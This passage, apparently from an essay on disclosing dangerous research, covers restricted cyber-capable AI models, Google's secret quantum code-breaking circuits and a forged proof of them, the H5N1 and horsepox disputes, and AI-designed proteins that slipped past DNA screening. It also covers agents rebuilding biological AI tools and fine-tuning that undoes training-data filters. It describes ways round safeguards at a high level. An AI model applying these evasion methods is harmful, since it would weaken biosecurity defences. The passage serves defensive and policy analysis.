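In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted some models to vetted users. According to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*, Anthropic gave selected researchers its Mythos Preview model under a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI gave others a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In effect, the companies followed Swire's advice to share information that greatly helps both attackers and defenders with some people and not others.

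Everyone else gets a model that refuses some requests, and refusals block defenders as well as attackers, because an administrator who wants to test a server asks for the same exploit as a thief. If one request in fifty is hostile, and a filter stops 99 percent of hostile requests and 10 percent of honest ones, it blocks 198 hostile requests and 980 honest ones out of every 10,000. About five in six of the blocked requests would come from defenders. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the limits for security professionals and open-source maintainers who apply. It only helps people who know about it and can show who they are, so it may exclude a volunteer who maintains a small library under a pseudonym.

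Vetting also lets a few companies decide who gets the best defences. In its principles for collective cyberdefence, OpenAI argues for giving capable models to more defenders and says that no single company should control the future. But each new user adds an account that an attacker could steal.

Neither vetting nor refusals work for an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot tried a limit that stays with the model, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

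The removal lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, doubling its failures. But the previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is ordinary skill at reading and fixing code, which a company can't remove without ruining the product. Users can also restore some of the missing knowledge by training the model on exploits, which helped Chen and colleagues' small model with one type of flaw. The removal probably most hinders people who lack the data or patience for such training. It may also make the model less useful to defenders, who can't apply to Moonshot for the missing knowledge.

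### How long a restriction lasts

In June 2026 Valsorda guessed that open models would catch up with the restricted ones in one to three months. By one measure this was about right, since GLM 5.3, released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. But the leading companies had released better models by then, and the broader estimates of the lag were four to eight months.

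A lead of four to eight months is long compared with a disclosure window. When a patch already exists, restricting the newest models for that long can protect most users until they install it. The restriction does not protect users from flaws that an older, freely available model can exploit.

Defenders have spent much of their lead finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Mythos Preview reached its first users in April, and by late November most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger still had no fix. Some of those unfixed flaws were serious, and a free model about as strong as Mythos Preview had been available since August.

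## Announcing a result while hiding the method

Someone who withholds the details of a discovery still has to convince people that it is real, or they may dismiss it as "theoretical", as software companies once did. Cryptographers have two tools for this, hash commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. In March 2026 Google used both when it announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin and much of the internet with fewer resources than previously thought necessary.

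### Proving something about a secret

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short string, its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a *hash commitment*, someone publishes the fingerprint first and the text later, so anyone can check that they match.

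Suppose Ana thinks she knows who will win a cooking competition but doesn't want to spoil it for her friends. She writes down the name and sends them only its hash. After the final, she sends the name, and they can confirm that she didn't change her prediction. But if there are only ten contestants, her friends could hash all ten names and see which one matches. Ana can prevent this by adding a long random string to the name before hashing it, and revealing that string at the end too.

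Scientists once did something similar with anagrams. Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it two years later, according to commenters on *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a post by the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson.

A commitment fixes what someone wrote, but until they reveal the text, nobody else can check whether it is correct. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing more. For example, Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Ben thinks they are identical. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben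 is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

### Google's hidden circuits

In elliptic-curve cryptography, a user's private key is a very large number, and the public key is a point on a curve computed from it. Ordinary computers can't work backwards from the point to the number in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could, using a method Peter Shor published in the 1990s. The resources needed depend on the *circuit*, the fixed list of operations the computer carries out. Two measures of these resources are the number of *logical qubits* (error-corrected units of quantum memory, each of which may take hundreds of physical qubits to build) and the number of *Toffoli gates* (resource-intensive operations that largely determine how long the attack takes).

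In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two circuits for breaking a 256-bit key. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design with a practical number of gates needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could find a key in around nine minutes if it did some of the work beforehand.

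Google withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof about the part of the attack that needs the most computation, which is adding two points on the elliptic curve. A complete attack repeats this step 28 times. Ordinary computers can simulate this kind of circuit, so Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 test cases, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates. The proof shows that a circuit passed these checks, and it keeps the circuit secret. Google also published the circuit's hash, which commits the company to that design.

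In Ana's game, Ben makes the proof convincing by choosing when to swap the balls. Google's program replaces Ben by generating the test cases from the circuit's own data, so nobody can pick easy tests first and then design a circuit to pass them. A circuit that failed on 1 percent of inputs would have practically no chance of passing all 9,024 tests. One that failed on one input in 10,000 would pass about 41 percent of the time, but Shor's method tolerates errors that rare.

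### Why Google withheld them

Google's team had published its earlier circuits for breaking another common system, RSA, in full. Babbush and colleagues argue that the growing risk of someone using such circuits justifies withholding new ones, but that estimates of what an attack requires should stay public. People who overestimate those requirements may delay moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which quantum computers aren't expected to break. They also worried that publishing estimates without evidence could cause panic, since a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. They compare their decision to coordinated disclosure of hardware flaws, where finders often wait longer than usual to publish because the flaws are so hard to fix.

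In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that the company had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to use the same method.

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who designed the circuits, described the decision as a compromise. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalls finding the main improvement about a year earlier and planning to publish it as usual, until colleagues questioned whether that was wise. He thought it possible, though not likely, that a code-breaking quantum computer could exist within years. He readily agreed to the zero-knowledge proof, but the team didn't expect the secret to last the year.

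### The forged proof

In April the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof of an apparently better circuit. According to the firm's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the proof exploited bugs in Google's checking program and involved no quantum breakthrough. One bug let a circuit carry out Toffoli gates without the program counting them. Another let it erase qubits in a way no real quantum circuit can. The forged proof reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the underlying circuit used almost six million.

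Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims were unaffected. But the forgery passed Google's original verification and was cryptographically indistinguishable from a proof of a real improvement. So until the fix, outsiders who believed the result were relying partly on Google's reputation, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs only move the need for trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with good documentation.

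### Schrottenloher's reconstruction

On 1 June, about two months after the announcement, Gidney congratulated a French researcher, Schrottenloher, on being the first to match Google's circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) had presented a full design with working code. The design needed about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer Toffoli gates.

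| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

The main idea came from a paper Google published in 2025 about a different quantum algorithm. Adding points on the curve requires division, and the usual method makes a long series of small decisions. The 2025 paper showed how to record those decisions compactly and replay them later, which saves memory. Gidney writes that he and his colleagues knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading their earlier papers and putting "two and two together". Improvements to one quantum circuit tend to help with others, so hiding this method properly would have meant holding back the earlier paper too.

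Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that the algorithm stayed secret for "only a few days", but the announcement and the matching design are dated two months apart.

### What AI contributed

Nothing suggests that AI made the crucial connection. Schrottenloher credits the idea to the 2025 paper, and his acknowledgments mention only people and a funding agency. Gidney attributes the result to Schrottenloher's reading of Google's papers. Schrottenloher was also unusually well prepared because he had already co-written a paper on reducing the qubits needed for the same attack.

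The one claim of an earlier, partial reconstruction comes from the founder of EigenCloud, who said, according to Coinlive, that two students had used AI agents to reach about 80 percent of Google's result in a weekend. Coinlive doesn't explain how the 80 percent was measured. The figure is harder to interpret because the public competition that followed began with a circuit that needed about 3.6 times the resources of Google's.

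That competition is much better evidence of what AI can do. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to reduce a circuit's qubit count multiplied by its Toffoli gate count. Between 30 May and 26 July they cut this product from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion, about half of Google's best figure of 2.99 billion. Their task was slightly easier than Google's because one of the two points was fixed in advance. When Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit for the kind of attack Google had in mind, the product was 1.96 billion, still about a third below Google's.

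No agent in the competition's records independently applied the record-and-replay method to this problem. Such circuits appeared only after Schrottenloher published his, and agents then quickly implemented and refined them. This doesn't prove agents couldn't have made the connection, because his paper came out only days after the competition began, when few people had joined and their tools for searching the literature were still basic. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), a follow-up paper, says human research remained essential and the agents' contribution can't be isolated from the records.

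By August, AI was producing strong circuits with less expert help. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that a system from the company doubleAI designed one with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates, a product of 1.20 billion. The two researchers who ran it lacked deep expertise in quantum computing. Schrottenloher's design and the competition's best circuits were already public by then, so the system improved on known work rather than reconstructing Google's secret from the announcement.

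AI did play an important part in a separate result released alongside Google's. The start-up Oratomic found a way to break the same cryptography with far fewer physical qubits on machines that use atoms. Ostrovsky (2026), in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, reports that key parts of the team's method initially performed about 1,000 times worse than they needed to. Robert Huang, a researcher on the team, then used language models to propose and test thousands of variations. He said that without AI the team would probably have tried a few ideas and concluded that the approach was impossible. John Preskill, also on the team, said people still drove the research.

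### What an announcement gives away

Huang's remark helps explain why knowing that something can be done is so useful. Suppose a research team thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a much cheaper circuit exists, and that if it does, the team has a 25 percent chance of finding it each month. After six months without success, the team should put the chance that the circuit exists at only about 4 percent, and the chance of finding it next month at about 1 percent. A sensible team would probably stop. If a rival then proves that the circuit exists, the chance of success next month rises to 25 percent. The team has learned nothing about the method but now has good reason to continue.

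Gidney compares this to the story of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. He also warns that a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Google's paper led directly to the competition with AI agents.

Google also revealed what kind of solution to look for. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their proof reveals two general features of the design, though they consider neither surprising. Goertzel, who runs an AI company, lists much more in *Google's Quantum Crypto Paper Tells You Quite a Lot*, including the number of point additions and how memory requirements grow with key size. In April, he guessed that three to five specialists could come within two or three times Google's gate count in six to twelve months.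 Schrottenloher, working alone, beat Google's gate count in two months.

A zero-knowledge proof of this kind can especially help AI agents, which work well on problems where a computer can grade every attempt. Google needed a program that could automatically check a secret circuit, and the competition used the same testing method to score entries. Google's announcement therefore gave rivals a target and a way to measure their progress towards it.

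This one case can't show how much the announcement sped up the reconstruction. The record-and-replay method had been public for about five months before the announcement, and no one else had published a circuit like Google's. Schrottenloher published one within two months of the announcement, but already worked on the problem and might have made the connection anyway. A commenter on Aaronson's post gives a faster example from 2017, when researchers announced an attack on a conventional cryptographic system without the details and someone else worked them out within a week.

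### The comparison with fission

Google's plan reminded Aaronson of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need. They didn't publish the answer, although scientists had discussed nuclear fission openly the year before. Aaronson wondered whether quantum computing was approaching a similar point.

Frisch and Peierls withheld their estimate, from which a wartime enemy could have learned whether a bomb was practical. Google published its estimate but withheld the design. If the most valuable information is that a goal is achievable, Google disclosed the kind of information the physicists had protected.

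People who rely on elliptic-curve cryptography can replace it, but they need years and a convincing reason to start, which announcing the result could provide. Knowing how little uranium a bomb needed would have given the public no comparable defence. The cryptographers and security experts whom Aaronson most respects rejected the parallel with the bomb. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that "the answer is that you publish". They added that if publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, that might be what needed to happen.

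### What two months were worth

PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) says the outcome confirms most cryptographers' suspicion that nobody can hide a circuit for long while publishing its resource requirements. Gidney similarly wrote that the benefits of the proof were negligible and that "we should just publish openly".

Bischoff's article makes the stronger claim that the secrecy "backfired". Compared with publishing everything in March, withholding the circuits kept a working design from the public for two months. Other people then produced better circuits than Google's, but they could have improved on a published one too, perhaps sooner. Announcing the result without the circuits looks worse when compared with saying nothing, because the announcement drew people to the problem. But silence would have left defenders without the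 warning. About a week after the Google and Oratomic papers, Cloudflare, which protects a large share of websites, moved up its deadline for preparing for quantum attacks to 2029. It didn't need the circuits to decide this, since the remedy is the same whatever circuit an attacker uses.

An attacker almost certainly could not have used the circuits in those two months, so the delay probably protected nobody. Bischoff puts the record at just under 100 logical qubits as of July 2026, and Google's smaller circuit needs about twelve times as many. According to PostQuantum's *Scott Aaronson Sounds the Alarm* (2026), experts whom Aaronson trusts think a code-breaking machine should be possible by around 2029. An attacker who has to wait until then loses nothing by getting the circuit in June 2026 instead of March.

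Two months could be valuable if someone already had a machine large enough for Google's circuits but too small for the older public designs. Post-quantum cryptography would take much longer to install, but some cryptocurrency owners could use the time to move their money to addresses whose public keys nobody has seen, which would protect it from attackers who need hours or days to find a key. But Gidney thinks publishing a proof in that situation would be "idiotic", because it would tell criminals or governments whom to threaten for the secret. Publishing a proof instead of the circuits therefore protects very little until such a machine exists, when it could endanger the researchers.

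Researchers have not settled on a common practice since then. The quantum computing company IonQ openly published what it calls a full-stack blueprint for the same attack. Its *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures* estimates that each attempt would take 19,397 physical qubits and 25.7 days. DoubleAI kept its circuit secret and, like Google, published a zero-knowledge proof.

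## Biological research, where no patch exists

If a paper shows how to make a virus spread more easily, no one can fix everyone's immune system the way a maintainer patches software. The nearest thing to a patch is a vaccine, which usually takes years to develop and then has to be given to people one at a time. Nor can people avoid the weakness in their own bodies, as cryptocurrency owners can avoid theirs by moving their coins to a safer address before anyone builds a code-breaking computer.

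Project Zero can use a disclosure deadline to put pressure on a vendor because the vendor can fix the flaw. A biologist who promised to publish in 90 days would have no one to pressure, because no one could issue a patch. Details of a software flaw also become less dangerous as people update or replace their machines, but instructions for making a dangerous virus stay useful for as long as people remain vulnerable to it, so there may never be an obvious date for releasing them.

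In the earlier exposure model, a delay without a patch only postponed the harm unless somebody used the time to build a defence. Suppose a vaccine is five years away, and publishing a method creates a 1 percent chance of serious misuse each year until it arrives. Publishing now carries a 4.9 percent chance of serious misuse before the vaccine arrives. If withholding the details keeps them from attackers for two years, only three years of risk remain, and the chance falls to 3.0 percent.

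Publication may also speed up the vaccine, because more laboratories can work on the problem. If the vaccine arrives one year sooner, the chance of misuse under publication is 3.9 percent, and withholding is still better. If it arrives three years sooner, the chance is 2.0 percent, and publishing is better. These figures are invented, but much of the debate over publication in biology is about which of the two effects is larger, and hardly anyone has measured either.

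### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus often kills the people it infects but rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions that spread between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu might behave in people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, according to Collins (2012), *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both papers before publication.

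The board wanted the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out some experimental details and results. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls that recommendation "unprecedented". On the ladder of detail, it would have given the public a description without the proof of concept.

Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, report two fears behind the request: that somebody could use the details in a bioterror attack, and that more laboratories would start working on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely. The second fear has no close equivalent in software, where a researcher can test someone else's exploit on a private machine without endangering anybody. Repeating a virus experiment adds to the risk of an accidental release even when the scientist means well.

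Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that knowledge of the altered virus could well be essential for developing treatments faster, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. He wanted scientists with a legitimate public health purpose to be able to get the omitted details on request. Fouchier's team disagreed with the board but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper.

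Opinion then moved towards publication. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened 22 flu and public health experts in Geneva, who recommended publishing the work in full, according to a New York Times report quoted by emptywheel (2012). NSABB examined revised versions of both papers at the end of March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further review and revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

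Like Google's quantum announcement, the redacted versions would have revealed that the goal was achievable. But even a competent virologist could not have worked out the missing results on paper, because nobody in 2011 could reliably predict what a given change would do to a flu virus. A rival would have had to repeat much of the experimental work, with trained staff, animals and a high-containment laboratory. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, so rediscovery was a real possibility, but both were among the world's leading flu laboratories.

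The months of delay produced new rules, but no vaccine or working system for sharing the details privately. The US government released guidelines for *dual-use research* (research that others could use to cause harm) the day before the board announced its second decision. Those guidelines could help with the next experiment, but they didn't protect anyone from any danger posed by this one.

### Horsepox

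Critics in the horsepox dispute asked for more secrecy but got less. Horsepox is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions before health workers eradicated it. By the summer of 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta had rebuilt infectious horsepox virus from pieces of DNA they ordered from a company for about $100,000. The public learned of the work from *Science* in July 2017. Kupferschmidt (2018), in *Critics see only risks, no benefits in horsepox paper*, recalls that the news caused alarm because the study might give terrorists a recipe for making smallpox.

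Several opponents of the horsepox work wrote to journals asking them not to publish the paper at all, according to MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*. PLOS ONE published it, including the method, on 19 January 2018. The next day, biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz wrote in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* that the research had crossed a red line and brought the return of smallpox a step closer.

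In biology, smallpox also comes closest to having a patch. A vaccine ended the disease, but routine vaccination then stopped, so few people today are immune and vaccine reserves are limited. The danger from a recipe for smallpox has therefore grown over time.

In CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, Evans said, "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field." If that is right, withholding the paper would have kept little from an expert, who could have assembled the method from earlier publications. But his critics' point still holds, because a single account of what worked spares the reader from finding the right papers, combining them and discovering which combinations fail. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) themselves conclude from the work that probably no virus that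 causes disease is beyond the reach of synthetic biology.

DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, judged that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attackers. This limit would not apply to attackers with a well-equipped laboratory and experienced virologists. They are also the most able to reconstruct a withheld method, so secrecy would have slowed them least.

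The project had weaker benefits than its funder had supposed. Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work hoping for a new smallpox vaccine. Its chief executive, Seth Lederman, told NPR that he wouldn't have been interested in synthesis had he known that a natural sample was obtainable. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one, which Evans had traced in 2014, as KPBS (2018) reports. On that account, withholding the method would have hindered vaccine research very little, and the premise that withholding details does less harm than it prevents looks stronger here than in the bird flu case.

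In neither dispute could anyone settle the matter for everybody. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the case was an example of the *unilateralist's curse*, where many people can each take a step that most of them think unwise, so the most optimistic one decides. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 1 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one will is 63 percent. The same applies to journals, because an author refused by one editor can try another. A precedent can also make the next step easier. Koblentz, in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, describes how Tonix later announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, and hardly anyone seemed to notice.

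### A patch for the screening software

Evans and Noyce bought their DNA from a commercial supplier. Before filling an order, many suppliers use software to check it for sequences from dangerous organisms or toxins. Because this software can be patched, Microsoft researchers were able to run a project that came closer to coordinated disclosure than anything in either virus dispute.

Researchers found that freely available AI tools could redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence looked unfamiliar while its predicted shape stayed much the same. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that screening software from four developers missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences in tests. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so they did not show that the redesigned proteins would do harm.

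According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team modelled its approach on how zero-days are handled. It worked confidentially for 10 months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and held back publication until suppliers had widely adopted the patches. The full project ran for about two years before Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. By then the screening software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

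The team consulted government agencies and experts about how much to release. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could check and extend the work, and others wanted restraint. The team chose *tiered access*. Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Approved users sign agreements that can include a promise of secrecy. IBBIS sorts the material by hazard and can release it if the danger passes. Microsoft provided an endowment to keep the system running. The arrangement resembles the private sharing that Alberts had asked for in 2011.

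An outsider can derive some of what IBBIS holds, because the design tools are public and a skilled user could produce other redesigned proteins. But the outsider lacks a record of which designs the screening missed. A design picked at random has a 97 percent chance of alerting a supplier with patched software, while someone holding the withheld records might be able to choose from the other 3 percent. Secrecy therefore keeps some of its value here even if AI can rebuild everything else, because the missing information comes from tests on other people's systems.

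The ten months of silence made a real defence possible, and later tests suggest it has lasted so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested the patched programs on a harder task, recognising redesigned sequences from short fragments. Two of the four did so reliably without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. The paper also cites *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues), a laboratory study of harmless proteins, as evidence that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that still works and evades detection by the patched software.

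That reassurance depends on the design tools staying roughly as they are. The screening flags sequences that resemble known threats, so it would miss working proteins that resemble nothing in nature. Programs that predict what a sequence does would help, but Wittmann and colleagues say none is ready for use. Screening also protects people only where suppliers use it, and IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that roughly 80 percent of commercial suppliers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully.

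### Rebuilding a biological AI tool from its paper

Some developers keep their biological AI tools private or give them only to approved users, an arrangement called managed access. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) gives two reasons for these restrictions: protecting commercial value and limiting misuse. Managed access does little for safety if an outsider can have an AI agent rebuild a tool from the paper describing it.

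Britain's AISI and SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested this directly. Earlier benchmarks had asked agents to reproduce machine-learning papers, but Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, knew of none that had asked them to rebuild biological tools. They chose one function from each of three:

- ProteinMPNN, released in 2022, proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape.
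- RFdiffusion3, released in 2025, generates new protein shapes. It is by far the most complex of the three.
- The third tool designs drug-like molecules. Its developers have described it in a public paper but never released the code, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't name it.

Each agent received either the abstract of the tool's paper or the whole paper, including any supplementary material. It had training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. Four models each made three attempts under both conditions. The score is the performance of the agent's tool on a single measure, as a percentage of the original's, so 100 means a match.

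| Average score with abstract / full paper | ProteinMPNN | Unnamed molecule designer | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 / 109.5 | 101.6 / 100.7 | 19.6 / 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 / 90.5 | 100.8 / 99.5 | 101.1 / 99.6 (copied known shapes) |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1 / 92.0 | 100.7 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9 / 76.7 | 100.5 / 99.9 | 2.1 / 18.2 |

An attempt cost about $13 on average for the molecule designer, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T are open-weight models, so a company's refusal would not stop somebody from using them this way. Claude Fable 5 refused, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues had to leave it out.

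The table overstates the agents' performance on RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores came from a lookup table of known protein structures, so it had not built a design tool. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60 percent, but almost every shape it produced lacked a structural feature that nearly all of the original tool's shapes contain. Muthupandiyan and colleagues count no attempt on RFdiffusion3 as a clear success.

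The failures are weak evidence that complex tools are safe from reconstruction. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran RFdiffusion3's own training code under the same limits, the code scored zero, so 12 hours on one processor may have been too little. ProteinMPNN's own code reached 89 percent under those limits, less than Claude Opus 5 scored working from the abstract alone.

The successes also need careful interpretation. For the molecule designer, the score measures the share of outputs that are chemically valid, and all four agents came within a point or two of the original whether they had the abstract or the paper. Because every agent passed, the test provides little evidence about whether they recovered what makes the tool valuable. The molecule designer was the only one of the three tools whose code is secret, so the case most relevant to managed access had the least demanding test.

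The main doubt about the ProteinMPNN results is that the models may have learned from its paper and code, which have been public since 2022. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, compared with 3 of 24 for the molecule designer. Claude Opus 5 had the largest overlap with the original code, an average of 6.3 percent, when it was given only the abstract. Its score of 101 may therefore partly reflect material that the experiment meant to withhold.

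Access to the full paper raised average scores for ProteinMPNN by only about 8 points, from 84.5 to 92.2. If that holds for tools the models have never seen, a developer who publishes an abstract and hides the method gains little. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself assure control over what a tool can do. They say the right response for developers remains unclear, but they favour more work on controlling data, which every agent in the experiment was given.

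### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers already withhold data from the models they train. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

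Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering by training models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the data. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others. The gap on viral proteins widened as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how changes affect non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much for viral proteins.

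So the models could not easily derive the excluded knowledge from the remaining data, as a developer would hope. But further training on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. That estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable data, most of which is already public. The results also measure general skill with viral proteins, and there is not yet a benchmark for how that skill translates into the ability to cause harm.

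Coding agents reduce the skill needed as well as the cost. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that a person with no background in biology used an agent to partly reverse Evo 2's exclusion in a weekend. They judged the resulting risk low because better models were already public. Before publishing, they showed a draft to AI companies, government bodies and biosecurity experts, and offered to wait up to 90 days, a figure taken from software disclosure. An AI company could use that time to change which tasks its agent will perform, although nobody could use it to recall copies of Evo 2.

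Maiwald and colleagues regarded their main finding as a possible information hazard, but published it because developers need to know that filtering alone is not enough. They withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for the additional training. They say the paper still describes the work in enough detail for others to reproduce it, so an outsider would need time and money more than knowledge to recreate what they withheld.

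Unpublished data is a better candidate for secrecy. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, cost around $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public collection of protein structures it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to build. An agent can rewrite a program from a description, but it can't deduce the results of experiments it has no information about. Righetti and colleagues therefore support identity checks and approval for access to especially dangerous new datasets. Maiwald and colleagues also found some support for this approach. Removing data on particular virus families mostly affected performance on those families, so controls on a narrow set of data might leave most other research unaffected.

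### What the laboratory still has to supply

A biological design has to be built before it can do anything, and it may not work, whereas a finished exploit runs as soon as somebody copies it. Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code*, discusses an experiment in which AI models designed viruses that infect only bacteria. The models produced about 700,000 designs. Researchers built the 285 most promising, and only 16 worked, or about one in eighteen. The researchers could find out which ones worked only by testing them in a laboratory.

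That barrier slows anyone who reconstructs a withheld result, and it depends little on what journals print. Much of it is a lack of what biologists call *tacit knowledge*, the practical judgement people acquire at the bench and rarely write down. In a 2025 trial, novices advised by language models did not do clearly better in the laboratory than novices without them, which seemed to confirm that written advice can't replace experience.

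Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Inexperience was therefore only part of the obstacle, and better models can remove the other part. In the same analysis, models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which would make inexperience a weak safeguard. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to reduce such risks, and more accurate advice does not by itself show that novices would succeed in the lab. The trial's novices used models from 2025, so its result does not establish how much current models would help the same people.

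## Publishing findings about AI systems

Some dangerous findings about AI systems resemble software flaws, which a developer can fix, while others resemble the findings in the virus papers, which nobody can fix. These findings fall into four kinds: a flaw that one developer can fix, a flaw that many models share, a measurement showing that a model has a dangerous capability, and a training method that makes models more capable. The four kinds differ considerably in what a delay achieves and who needs the withheld details.

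### Flaws in one company's model

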